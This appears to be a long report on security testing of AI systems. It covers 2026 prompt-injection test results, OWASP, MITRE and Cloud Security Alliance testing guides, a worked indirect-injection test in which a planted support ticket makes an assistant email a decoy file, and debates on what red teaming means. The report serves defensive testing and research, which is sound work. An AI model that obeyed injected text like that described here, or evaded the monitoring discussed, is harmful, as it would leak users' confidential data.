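David C groups the main defences against prompt injection into three kinds: detecting malicious text, training the model to prioritise genuine instructions, and marking which text is data. He regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. But he still recommends making attacks harder, and the 2026 results suggest that this is worth doing.

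In the September coding test, Anthropic also ran the stronger attacker against Opus 5 with "probes" switched on, which inspect the material an agent fetches and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The probes cut the attacker's success rate from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%. An attacker who previously needed one try would now need five or six on average, and each extra try gives the defender another chance to notice. But the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once, so a count of broken scenarios shows no improvement, even though the probes greatly reduced the success rate per attempt.

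The value of a safeguard also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in later versions of the test. If this version also used 14, the safeguards prevented attacks in only three more scenarios.

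Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of tasks, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application. A wrong answer can do harm, but most owners would worry more about an attack that changes an application.

The best result so far comes from browser agents. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten prompt injection attempts in each. 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with the company's strongest protection, which combines the probes with a second check on the agent's actions. The news site The Decoder headlined its story *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

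By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent. But the ten attempts at each scenario are similar, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which raises the bound to 2.3%. Even that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. For a later version of the test with 110 scenarios, Anthropic explained that testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them. Again, none succeeded against Opus 5 with the full protection on. This is good evidence that the protection stops strong existing attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

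### Fixes that don't stay fixed

OpenAI could repeat the resignation-letter attack on its retrained browser agent and see the attack fail. But that result would cover only that text and perhaps similar text, because the retraining made the attack less likely to succeed and left the agent still able to mistake text it reads for instructions.

The system under test can also change without the tester's knowledge. The old version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in September, on the same 40 scenarios. The rate probably rose because the September test included the live product's safety filter, which passes requests that might involve hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In that test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response. Sonnet 5 had no such diversions, and the success rate against it barely changed, from 0.31% to 0.3%,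 which supports this explanation.

The diversions had an even larger effect on Fable 5.1. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. So a safeguard against misuse by hackers had exposed users to these attacks. A tester who attacked Fable 5.1 on its own would have missed this.

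Even Gray Swan, which specialises in AI security testing, ran some tests with the wrong setting without realising it. Some runs were labelled "without thinking", meaning that the model was supposed to answer without first writing out its reasoning, but Anthropic had changed a default setting, so the newer models reasoned in those runs anyway. Gray Swan found and corrected the error, and Anthropic disclosed it. An ordinary customer who buys access to a model may never notice such a change.

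New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, about two months after the release of Opus 5. It reports that the new model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. That is encouraging, but a company that switches models has no guarantee that its earlier test results still apply. The payment card industry requires testing once a year and after any significant change. If companies took that rule literally, they would have to test an AI system every few weeks.

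### What a standard test still covers

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and ordinary testing works on it. Bahmad names authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limiting as parts that still behave predictably. A tester can check whether one customer can log in as another, whether the interface between the chatbot and the order database accepts requests from strangers, and whether the server has a known, unpatched flaw. This work is still worth doing because, as Goh points out, serious attackers mostly do ordinary things.

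A tester can verify an output filter in the usual way if it follows a rule, such as blocking any message that contains a card number. But many newer filters, including Anthropic's probes, make statistical judgements, so testers need to use repeated trials and adaptive attacks on them, as they do on the model.

Permissions matter more in an AI system than in most software. David C advises owners to assume that an attacker who succeeds with prompt injection can do anything the agent's tools allow. A penetration tester can find out what the tools allow without attacking the model, for example by checking whether the agent's account can send email to outside addresses. If ordinary code blocks an action, the block will hold however many times an attacker tries. Owners can use such blocks to limit the damage from prompt injection, which they can't reliably prevent.

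Ordinary controls can also lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker who gets a hundred tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If a rate limit or an alert stops the attacker after ten tries, the chance falls to 18%. David C similarly recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A limit on each account does much less against an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand people.

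## Published methods for testing AI systems

OWASP has issued at least four documents that testers can use to go beyond a standard penetration test, and the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) and MITRE have issued others. Some list risks or attacks, one lists security requirements, and the rest explain how to carry out a test. Their advice on what to attack is largely the same, but they mostly leave open how much testing is enough and what result counts as a pass. Two competent testers could therefore follow the same guide and reach opposite verdicts.

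### Lists of risks and attacks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the counterpart of its 2003 list for web applications. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains the list, announced the 2026 edition on 2 September and counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. In the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the ten risks are:

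1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (an AI system with more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (running up the owner's computing use)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the searchable store of documents that a model draws on)
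10. Improper output handling

A tester can use the OWASP Top 10 to check that a test plan doesn't leave out a major risk. The ranking is less useful because it depends mostly on opinion. Earlier editions relied on expert consensus, and the 2026 ranking gives a community vote 75% of the weight and incident data 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The data came from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone.

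According to CyberSaint, OWASP's explanation is that years of defensive work have reduced the number of successful attacks. That may be right, but the records would look much the same if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed. Citadelo, a testing firm, says the incidents came from public vulnerability databases. Such databases mainly record flaws in products, so they could easily miss an attack on one company's chatbot.

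The vote and the data agree more closely on other risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, says the agreement is clearest for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Misinformation rose two places, but Invicti, which sells security scanning, thinks practitioners still underrate it because they are judging by how people used to use LLMs.

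MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and includes dated cases. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, includes a case from 24 June 2025 involving Cursor, an AI code editor. Researchers at Backslash Security built a tool that fetches web pages for Cursor, and showed that the tool could carry an indirect prompt injection that might make Cursor run malicious commands. The case is labelled "exercise" because it was a research demonstration. Testers can use ATLAS to look up precedents for an attack and describe it in terms other testers will recognise, but ATLAS isn't a test procedure.

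### A catalogue of requirements

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0, released in 2026, describes what a secure AI system should have. OWASP modelled it on its verification standard for web applications. AISVS has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which run from the integrity of training data to monitoring, and each belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. OWASP advises most systems in live use to aim for at least Level 2.

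The tester and the system's owner pick a level, and the tester checks the system against each requirement. One requirement is that the credentials an agent uses to identify itself "rotate on a defined schedule". The tester can verify this by reading the configuration and checking when the credentials last changed.

Other requirements are harder to verify. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard mentions one for screening what an agent's tools return, to catch indirect prompt injections before they reach the model. A tester can easily confirm that a screen exists, but measuring how many attacks it stops takes repeated and adaptive tests. Testers might disagree about whether that measurement is necessary. OWASP also maintains a research wiki that suggests how to verify each requirement and notes where the tools are immature or the research is unfinished.

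Mark Beard of LRQA, which sells AI penetration tests, recommends the standard as a way to strengthen them. He makes the fair point that a company's governance documents don't prove its controls work.

### Instructions for testers

The OWASP AI Testing Guide most closely resembles OWASP's guide for web testers. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and describes its four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP's published files for the guide include 32 test cases, half as many as the web guide had in 2008: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. A tester chooses the cases that fit the system, such as indirect prompt injection for an assistant that reads documents, or membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) for a model trained on medical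 files.

Judging by their titles, about ten of the 32 test cases mainly cover matters other than attacks, such as biased content, explainability and consent to the use of data. These are worth testing, but a client who asks for "a test against the OWASP guide" should check whether the supplier means all 32 cases or only the security ones. One copy of the guide, an add-on for AI assistants on skills.cat, advertises 44 test cases rather than 32.

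OWASP lists the AI Testing Guide as an "incubator" project, its label for projects at an early stage, and counts 24 contributors. Rob van der Veer founded OWASP's AI Exchange, an online reference work, in 2022. It became a "flagship" project, a higher rank, in March 2025, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. In the same overview, OWASP promises continuous updates and gives its own opinion that the AI Exchange is "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security.

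*AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, now has detailed procedures between its list of threats and its review of testing tools. An older edition did not have these procedures. The chapter sets out nine steps for testing prompt injection and a separate procedure for evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input, such as a slightly altered image, to make a model get its task wrong. It also gives advice on testing agents and systems that retrieve documents.

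OWASP recommends the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* as the main method for simulated attacks on agents. The guide was published on 28 May 2025 for experienced testers. Its lead author, Huang (2025), divides the work into 12 categories of threat, some of which have no close equivalent in chatbot testing. In "checker-out-of-the-loop", for instance, testers find out whether a person or an automated monitor still gets a warning when an agent exceeds its limits. Other tests check whether an agent gives up temporary permissions after a task, and whether investigators can trace its actions to the person or system responsible.

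Huang warns that some of the methods are "emerging practices rather than established standards". The guide leaves out risk assessment, detailed fixes and traditional application testing, so a tester needs other documents to turn findings into a plan.

### A worked example

The example below applies the steps in OWASP's AI Exchange, combined with OWASP's advice on agents and document search, to an invented company with invented results. Employees use an assistant that searches the company's wiki, shared drive and support tickets and can send email from their accounts. The company wants to know whether an outsider could use the assistant to steal documents.

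The tester first builds a threat model by listing every source of documents, who can write to it, which employees may see which files, and what the email tool can do. The tester notices that any customer can open a support ticket and that the assistant searches tickets alongside internal files, so an outsider can put text where the assistant will read it. The tester and the company agree on what the test will cover and what harm would be unacceptable, in this case a confidential file reaching an outside address. This step produces a written scope and a map of inputs and permissions. OWASP wants testers to report anything they leave untested as a finding.

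Before attacking the model, the tester checks the ordinary controls around it. Using a junior employee's account, the tester queries the document index directly to see whether it returns salary files. If it does, the system fails this check even if the model would have refused to use the files, because the index has already released them to someone without permission. The tester also sends requests straight to the email tool, since OWASP points out that a control written only into the model's instructions isn't enforced against prompt injection. Each check produces a pass or fail result. For example, if the index respects permissions but the email tool will send to any address, the index passes and the email tool fails.

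The tester next chooses the attacks and can take known ones from a public collection or a testing tool. Huang lists one such collection, AgentDojo, which has 629 security test cases in settings such as email and banking. The tester checks that the chosen attacks cover the main strategies, including overriding instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, hiding text and encoding it. The tester then removes attacks whose harm the company is willing to tolerate, such as making the assistant rude to an employee, but keeps them on file in case the company changes its mind. This leaves 40 attacks. As evidence, the tester keeps a dated list with a reason for each omission.

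A generic attack may not target anything this company values, so the tester rewrites all 40 attacks to make the assistant find a confidential file and email it to an address the tester controls. The tester plants a decoy file to avoid exposing a real one. To detect whether each attack succeeds, an automatic check searches outgoing mail for the decoy. This works better than reading the assistant's replies, because the assistant could send the file without mentioning it. The evidence from this step is a set of attacks paired with checks.

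The tester submits the attacks as support tickets instead of typing them into the chat window, so that they go through the same indexing and filters as a real customer's ticket. The tester then asks the assistant the kinds of questions that employees ask. Some tickets match these questions closely and others only loosely, because a search system sometimes returns unexpected documents. For each attempt, the tester records separately whether the assistant retrieved the ticket and whether it followed the ticket's instructions, because the attempt doesn't test the model's resistance if the search never found the ticket.

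OWASP also recommends varying attacks automatically, such as by using synonyms, different encodings or changes of format, to see whether the variants get past filters that recognise the original. In this example, the 40 attacks already include such variants.

The tester now runs the attacks repeatedly, using the same model version, permissions and settings as the live system. Suppose the tester runs each of the 40 attacks 25 times, for 1,000 runs in all. The assistant retrieves the ticket in 600 runs and emails the decoy in 12. Two attacks account for all 12 successes, with six each.

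The tester could report that the attacks succeeded in 1.2% of all runs, in 2% of the runs where the assistant retrieved the ticket, or in 24% of the runs of the two attacks that worked. All three figures are correct, but the owner most needs the last one, because an attacker who finds an attack that works will reuse it. If 24% is the true rate for each of those two attacks, a tester who ran every attack only once would have a 58% chance of seeing no successes. The evidence from this step is a log of every run, with the versions and settings used.

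To judge the harm, the tester looks at what happened in the 12 successful runs. Each email contained the decoy, which stands for a confidential file, so the tester rates the harm as severe. OWASP lets testers take a fast response into account, so the tester also checks whether the attacks set off an alert, and finds that none did. As evidence, the tester records a severity judgement for each success and attaches the email.

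In OWASP's procedure, a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers know the attacks in the set, so the likelihood of indirect prompt injection depends on whether an attacker can plant the text unnoticed. Any customer can open a ticket, so the assistant fails despite the low overall rate, because OWASP warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because they are rare. If the assistant searched only documents written by the finance department, the same 12 emails might have led to a pass. The evidence to record is the verdict and the reasons for it, including any risk the company has chosen to accept.

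The company then changes the email tool so that it holds any message to an outside address until the user approves it. The tester checks this rule directly and reruns the 40 attacks. The user is now a possible weak point, because a busy employee might approve a message without reading it. OWASP suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or a stream of approval requests can defeat this kind of human check. The tester also gives the assistant ordinary tasks to check that the new rule doesn't stop people from working. The evidence is a comparison of results before and after the change. The company should repeat the test regularly, and at least before each deployment, with an updated set of attacks.

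### Where two testers could disagree

Another tester could reasonably have made several choices in the example differently. The AI Exchange and the Cloud Security Alliance guide handle these choices as follows.

| Choice | AI Exchange (OWASP) | Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (Huang) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | "Multiple times", with no number | Left to the testers |
| Coverage | Testers set a minimum in advance and report the gaps | 12 categories of threat |
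| Pass threshold | Fail if the harm is unacceptable given its likelihood | Testers agree their own measures |
| Who or what judges | A search pattern, generative AI or a person | A mix of people and automated comparison |
| Agents | General steps, with extra tests for tools, sessions and messages between agents | The subject of the whole guide |

Leaving the number of runs unspecified has a large effect, as the 58% chance of overlooking the flaw shows. No single number would suit every system, but OWASP's procedure for evasion has a better rule than "multiple times", which is that testers keep searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. In OWASP's example, the target is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph, and the likely attackers include an experienced machine learning expert with several days to spare. The tester therefore takes the time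 to train a copy of the model, uses it to prepare altered images, and finds one that would cause unacceptable harm when given to the real model. Testers could apply the same rule to prompt injection. They would still have to agree on who the attacker is, but they could at least explain in their report why they stopped when they did.

Coverage looks easiest to standardise, since testers can all work from the same list. AISVS goes furthest in specifying what a tester must check. But two testers can cover the same strategies with attacks of very different strength, like those of Anthropic's old and new automated attackers. OWASP asks for attacks that represent "the state of the art", but that may not settle which attacker to use. The recommended variations also fall short of an adaptive test, because software can swap synonyms without learning from the previous failure. Huang does include tests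 of adaptive manipulation for agents.

The pass threshold depends on what harm the owner will accept, and a hospital and a car dealership have different things to lose. Two products that both "passed" may therefore have met different standards. To compare them, a customer would need to see the attacks, their success rates and the reasoning behind each verdict. OWASP helps by telling testers of agents to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

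Some governments ask testers to decide explicitly how much to test and what counts as a pass. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has separate steps in its first stage for "calibrating the extent of testing" and "setting the thresholds". In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires government agencies to define how they decide whether a test has passed, and to consider statistical techniques when a system's output varies. Rules like these make it harder for a team to choose a threshold after seeing the results, though two teams may still choose different thresholds.

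The choice of judge matters less when an attack leaves a trace that testers can check directly, such as the decoy appearing in outgoing mail in the worked example. Testers looking for offensive or misleading answers have to rely on people or on another model. Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases that Huang lists, has an automated scorer with 91.5% accuracy, so it has the same weakness as the Oulu framework's judge when attacks rarely work. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants testers and developers to have some independence from each other, which seems sensible when the verdict depends on someone's judgement.

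There is also disagreement about which list applies to agents. Respan, a software vendor, explains that OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a model that is a component of an application. Once the model can call tools, remember earlier sessions and cause effects elsewhere, the risk belongs to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP advises reading both, since many incidents are borderline cases. The email assistant is also a borderline case. A tester who treats it as a chatbot might send only single messages, while a tester who treats it as an agent would also try to steer it gradually over a long conversation. OWASP warns that an agent's success against single messages doesn't predict how well it will resist attacks over a whole session.

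Testers using different methods may also rank the same findings differently. OWASP suggests ranking an agent's flaws by how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the effects last between sessions, whether they can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse them. Huang tells testers to prioritise by severity but leaves the framework for doing so to other documents.

### A method taking shape, or too many guides

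The number of published methods could be a sign that a common method is taking shape. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its guide with contributors from the AI Exchange, and OWASP refers readers to that guide for simulated attacks on agents. OWASP designed AISVS to supply detailed controls for the risks in both of its Top 10 lists. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has expanded the links from its 2026 list to other frameworks, including ATLAS, and has released a separate "crosswalk" to help organisations connect its guidance with established security frameworks. OWASP and Huang also describe similar procedures, in which testers define scenarios, run them, analyse the results, rank the findings and recommend fixes.

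The other reading is that there are too many overlapping guides. Tech Jacks Solutions counted 15 threats to agents in one OWASP list, 9 techniques in ATLAS, 12 categories in the Cloud Security Alliance guide, and 39 threats in MAESTRO, the Alliance's framework for modelling threats to agents. These counts may already be out of date, but they show how differently experts can divide the same subject. Security firms add their own material, such as NVISO's series of articles with eleven worked examples. Beard welcomes AISVS but describes the governance landscape it joins as "already crowded".

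Overlap between these methods can cause misunderstandings. OWASP's AI Testing Guide has four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP's AI Exchange also has four layers for penetration tests of agents, but they are the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the communication between agents. A claim to have covered "all four OWASP layers" could therefore refer to either of two quite different tests.

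Frequent revisions make it harder to compare tests over time. The Top 10 document grew from 46 pages to 122 in its 2026 edition, according to Citadelo. OWASP was already working on AISVS 1.01 when version 1.0 was the latest stable release, and it warns that a requirement's number may change between versions. It handles this well by locking each published version and asking people to cite the version with the number. The AI Exchange is a bigger problem because it changes continuously, so a client who wants to repeat last year's test may need a saved copy of the procedure. Still, the guides need frequent updates because attacks and AI systems are changing too.

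The evidence fits the first reading for the vocabulary and the order of the steps, and the second for the verdicts. Having several guides is the lesser problem, since ordinary penetration testing also had several methodologies in 2008. The more serious problem is that even a tester who follows the AI Exchange or the Cloud Security Alliance guide faithfully must still decide how many runs to do, how strong the attacks should be and what threshold to use.

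Researchers could directly measure how much this matters by giving several teams the same assistant and guide, then comparing their verdicts. If the teams mostly agreed, the overlap between guides would be a minor problem. If they disagreed, merging the guides wouldn't help much unless the new guide also settled those three choices.

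## Competing meanings of AI red teaming

Two clients who ask for "AI red teaming" may get different kinds of tests. The term can mean attacking a deployed system, trying to make a model produce harmful output, or checking whether a system treats some people worse than others. Attacking a deployed system is clearly AI security, while checking for unfair treatment usually isn't, because it involves no attacker. Provoking harmful output falls somewhere in between.

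### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The purpose was to find weak points in a plan by having someone think like the opponent.

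In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems. Today a cyber red team usually imitates a particular kind of attacker, and its work is usually broader than a penetration test. It may send staff fake emails or try to get into the building, and it often checks whether the defenders notice.

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" and applied it to work that doesn't involve breaking into systems. In 2022, Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to get harmful text out of its models. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then. Late in 2023, a US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a search for flaws that included "harmful or discriminatory outputs", undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. That definition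 covers all three activities. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but people still use the term broadly.

Research has concentrated on harmful output. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorted 104 papers by the kind of risk they studied. Of these, 69 studied risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt purely with output that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data. The search terms included "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules), which probably skewed the sample.

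Companies may use the term "AI red teaming" differently. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes it as imitating real-world attacks on complete systems, though the company's team looks for both safety and security problems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on when attack success rates count as measurements, calls the term's current meaning "overly broad" and limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking.

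### One chatbot, three tests

Suppose a letting agency has a chatbot that answers questions about flats, books viewings and reads the payslips that applicants upload. Three suppliers could all offer to red team it, yet each do quite different work.

| | Attack on the system | Probe for harmful output | Audit for social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Upload a payslip that contains hidden instructions | Pose as a user who wants illegal or dangerous advice | Send matching enquiries that differ only in name or dialect |
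| Possible finding | The chatbot sends the tester another applicant's payslip | The chatbot explains how to forge a payslip | The chatbot offers fewer viewings to people who write in one dialect |
| Who has to act | The agency's developers and security team | The model's vendor, or whoever runs the agency's filters | The agency's managers and lawyers, with the developers |

The tests also need different kinds of evidence. One stolen payslip is enough to show that the system has a serious flaw, but the auditor can't learn much from one conversation, because unfair treatment only shows up in a comparison. If the chatbot offers a viewing to 60% of one group and 50% of another, the auditor needs almost 400 enquiries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

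The chatbot could do well on two of these tests and badly on the other. A supplier that had only asked the chatbot for illegal advice could still truthfully tell the agency's customers that it had red-teamed the chatbot.

### What practitioners say they do

Two interview studies asked people what their red teaming involves. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who had created or reused public collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, including company red teamers, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager. More than half had less than a year's experience.

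Neither sample provides much information about professional penetration testers. Alvarado Garcia's team excluded work on security exploits, and Ren's team excluded people whose testing didn't concern harm to users. Both studies are better evidence about testing for harmful outputs than about attacks on deployed systems.

Participants disagreed about what AI red teaming is. Of the 22 interviewees, 20 described it as searching an enormous space of possible prompts, and two described it as detecting inappropriate content. One contractor in China said the job was "simulating adversarial hackers", while a risk management expert there compared it to content moderation done in advance.

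Testing was often narrow in scope, and 19 of the 22 tested only single prompts. One of the other three had found that a model that refuses a direct question about building a bomb may answer it after a longer conversation that hides the purpose. In China, the risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company worked in a team of four that divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it.

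Testers who weren't given a list of harms had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. A foreign researcher couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Others weren't sure whether a model violates copyright by reciting an Ed Sheeran lyric, so they didn't know whether to count the attack as a success.

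All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had red teamed LLMs with experts from other fields. One said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. In China, red teams often lacked senior members. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and on another project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, which defends the system.

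Testing also tended to come late. Eleven of the Chinese participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. At that stage, a serious finding can force a redesign and delay the launch. One tester recalled that five days into an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused its sensors. Managers eventually ordered the team to stop attacking.

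More usefully, other participants routinely wrote up the problems, sent them to the relevant departments and suggested fixes. University researchers said they reported findings to regulators. Companies had less reason to do so. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and Ren's team found some participants through others, who may share their employers or opinions. But the conflict of interest isn't specific to China. When any company tests a finished product shortly before launch, the people who want to launch it have a reason to prefer a mild report.

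### Testing the model and neglecting the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the software, people and decisions around it. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At the letting agency, it might ask why a chatbot that books viewings needs to read payslips. If the agency removed that access, hidden instructions could no longer make the chatbot leak payslips, even if the model followed them.

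Their paper is an argument and contains no new data. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting ordinary software flaws. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

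Published papers aren't a fair sample of practice, though, because academics often have access only to the model and companies rarely publish tests of their own systems. Microsoft says it tests complete systems, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guide for agents covers tools and permissions as well as the model. The complaint therefore fits the research literature better than the whole field. Ren's interviews do support the related complaint that red teams arrive too late.

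The proposed remedy would make the term even vaguer. If red teaming also includes questioning the business case, the design and the plan for deleting old data, a client has even less idea what a supplier will do. Somebody should ask those questions, but that work could have another name.

### Is it a new discipline?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its practices. Their best argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through the AI, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating any real attacker.

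They also point to three things that cyber red teams have and AI red teams often lack: a threat model, rules of engagement and reporting duties. They say a threat model has to specify the attacker's aims and resources. Without one, a team can spend weeks getting a chatbot to reveal something that anyone could find with a web search. Rules of engagement are a written agreement on the scope, the limits and the legal protection for testers. Reporting duties require the testers to demonstrate each flaw and explain the risk, and the owner to work with them on a remedy.

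Such an agreement might have helped in some cases described in the interviews. One participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its research involved generating harmful content, which violated the terms of use. Advance permission for good-faith research could have prevented that. Written rules might also have made it harder for the weather system's managers to end the test when they disliked the results.

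One objection is that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, so cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and have experience with flaws that nobody can fully fix, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Defenders handle Spectre by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding other layers of protection. This is a good reply, and close to what the NCSC's David C advises for prompt injection.

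Social harms are much harder to fit into a cyber exercise because a cyber red team starts from an adversary. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this draws attention away from harms that no adversary causes. They cite research that found language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Similarly, if a letting agency's chatbot offered an applicant fewer viewings because of their dialect, the applicant would be harmed without anyone having attacked the chatbot.

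The objectors also care about who decides what counts as harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), by Tarleton Gillespie and others, calls for research into who makes these judgements on red teams, and how. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues relay the criticism that in-house teams favour the developers' categories of harm over the ones users would name. They describe three public exercises meant to correct this. One enrolled 457 US residents, and another looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. Their short paper doesn't compare the results with an in-house team's, so it can't show that the public found harms professionals would have missed.

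Sinha and colleagues accept that security staff can't judge everything, and recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons. Consulting these experts may not be enough. A company in Ren's study asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot, but users found the standard psychological questionnaires confusing or irritating when a chatbot delivered them. The psychologists knew about patients but had little experience of how people behave with a chatbot.

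Much of this dispute arises because people use "red teaming" to mean different activities. For attacks on deployed systems, Sinha and colleagues have the better case, since sociologists have little to add on how to steal data. Testing for unfair treatment needs comparison groups and knowledge of the people affected, which adversary emulation doesn't supply, so it would be clearer to call it an audit. Security writers make a similar distinction. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review quotes a warning that red teaming "is not an audit". Probing for harmful output needs skill at attacking models and someone who can judge the answers. All three activities would benefit from a written scope and an agreement about who receives the results.

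### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The best-known source of this charge against AI red teaming is a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues. They say that presenting the kind of red teaming defined in public documents as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater, but they accept that companies may do effective work in private.

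"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat and the DEF CON event. Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. A developer may be able to reduce a problem enough to release the product, but the developers often said little about their remedies, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had done so. Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only three of the six cases. In all six cases, however, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so it is hard to dismiss as mere theater.

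Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that red teaming helps to make companies' safety claims acceptable even though it can't guarantee safety. Part of their argument is that nobody can test every path through a program, so conclusions about the untested paths rest on assumptions. But the same limit applies to every penetration test, and testing a sample is security theater only when somebody presents the results as a guarantee.

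A red-teaming exercise with vague instructions can still prove that a flaw exists, for example if a tester gets another applicant's payslip out of the chatbot. A lack of findings proves much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

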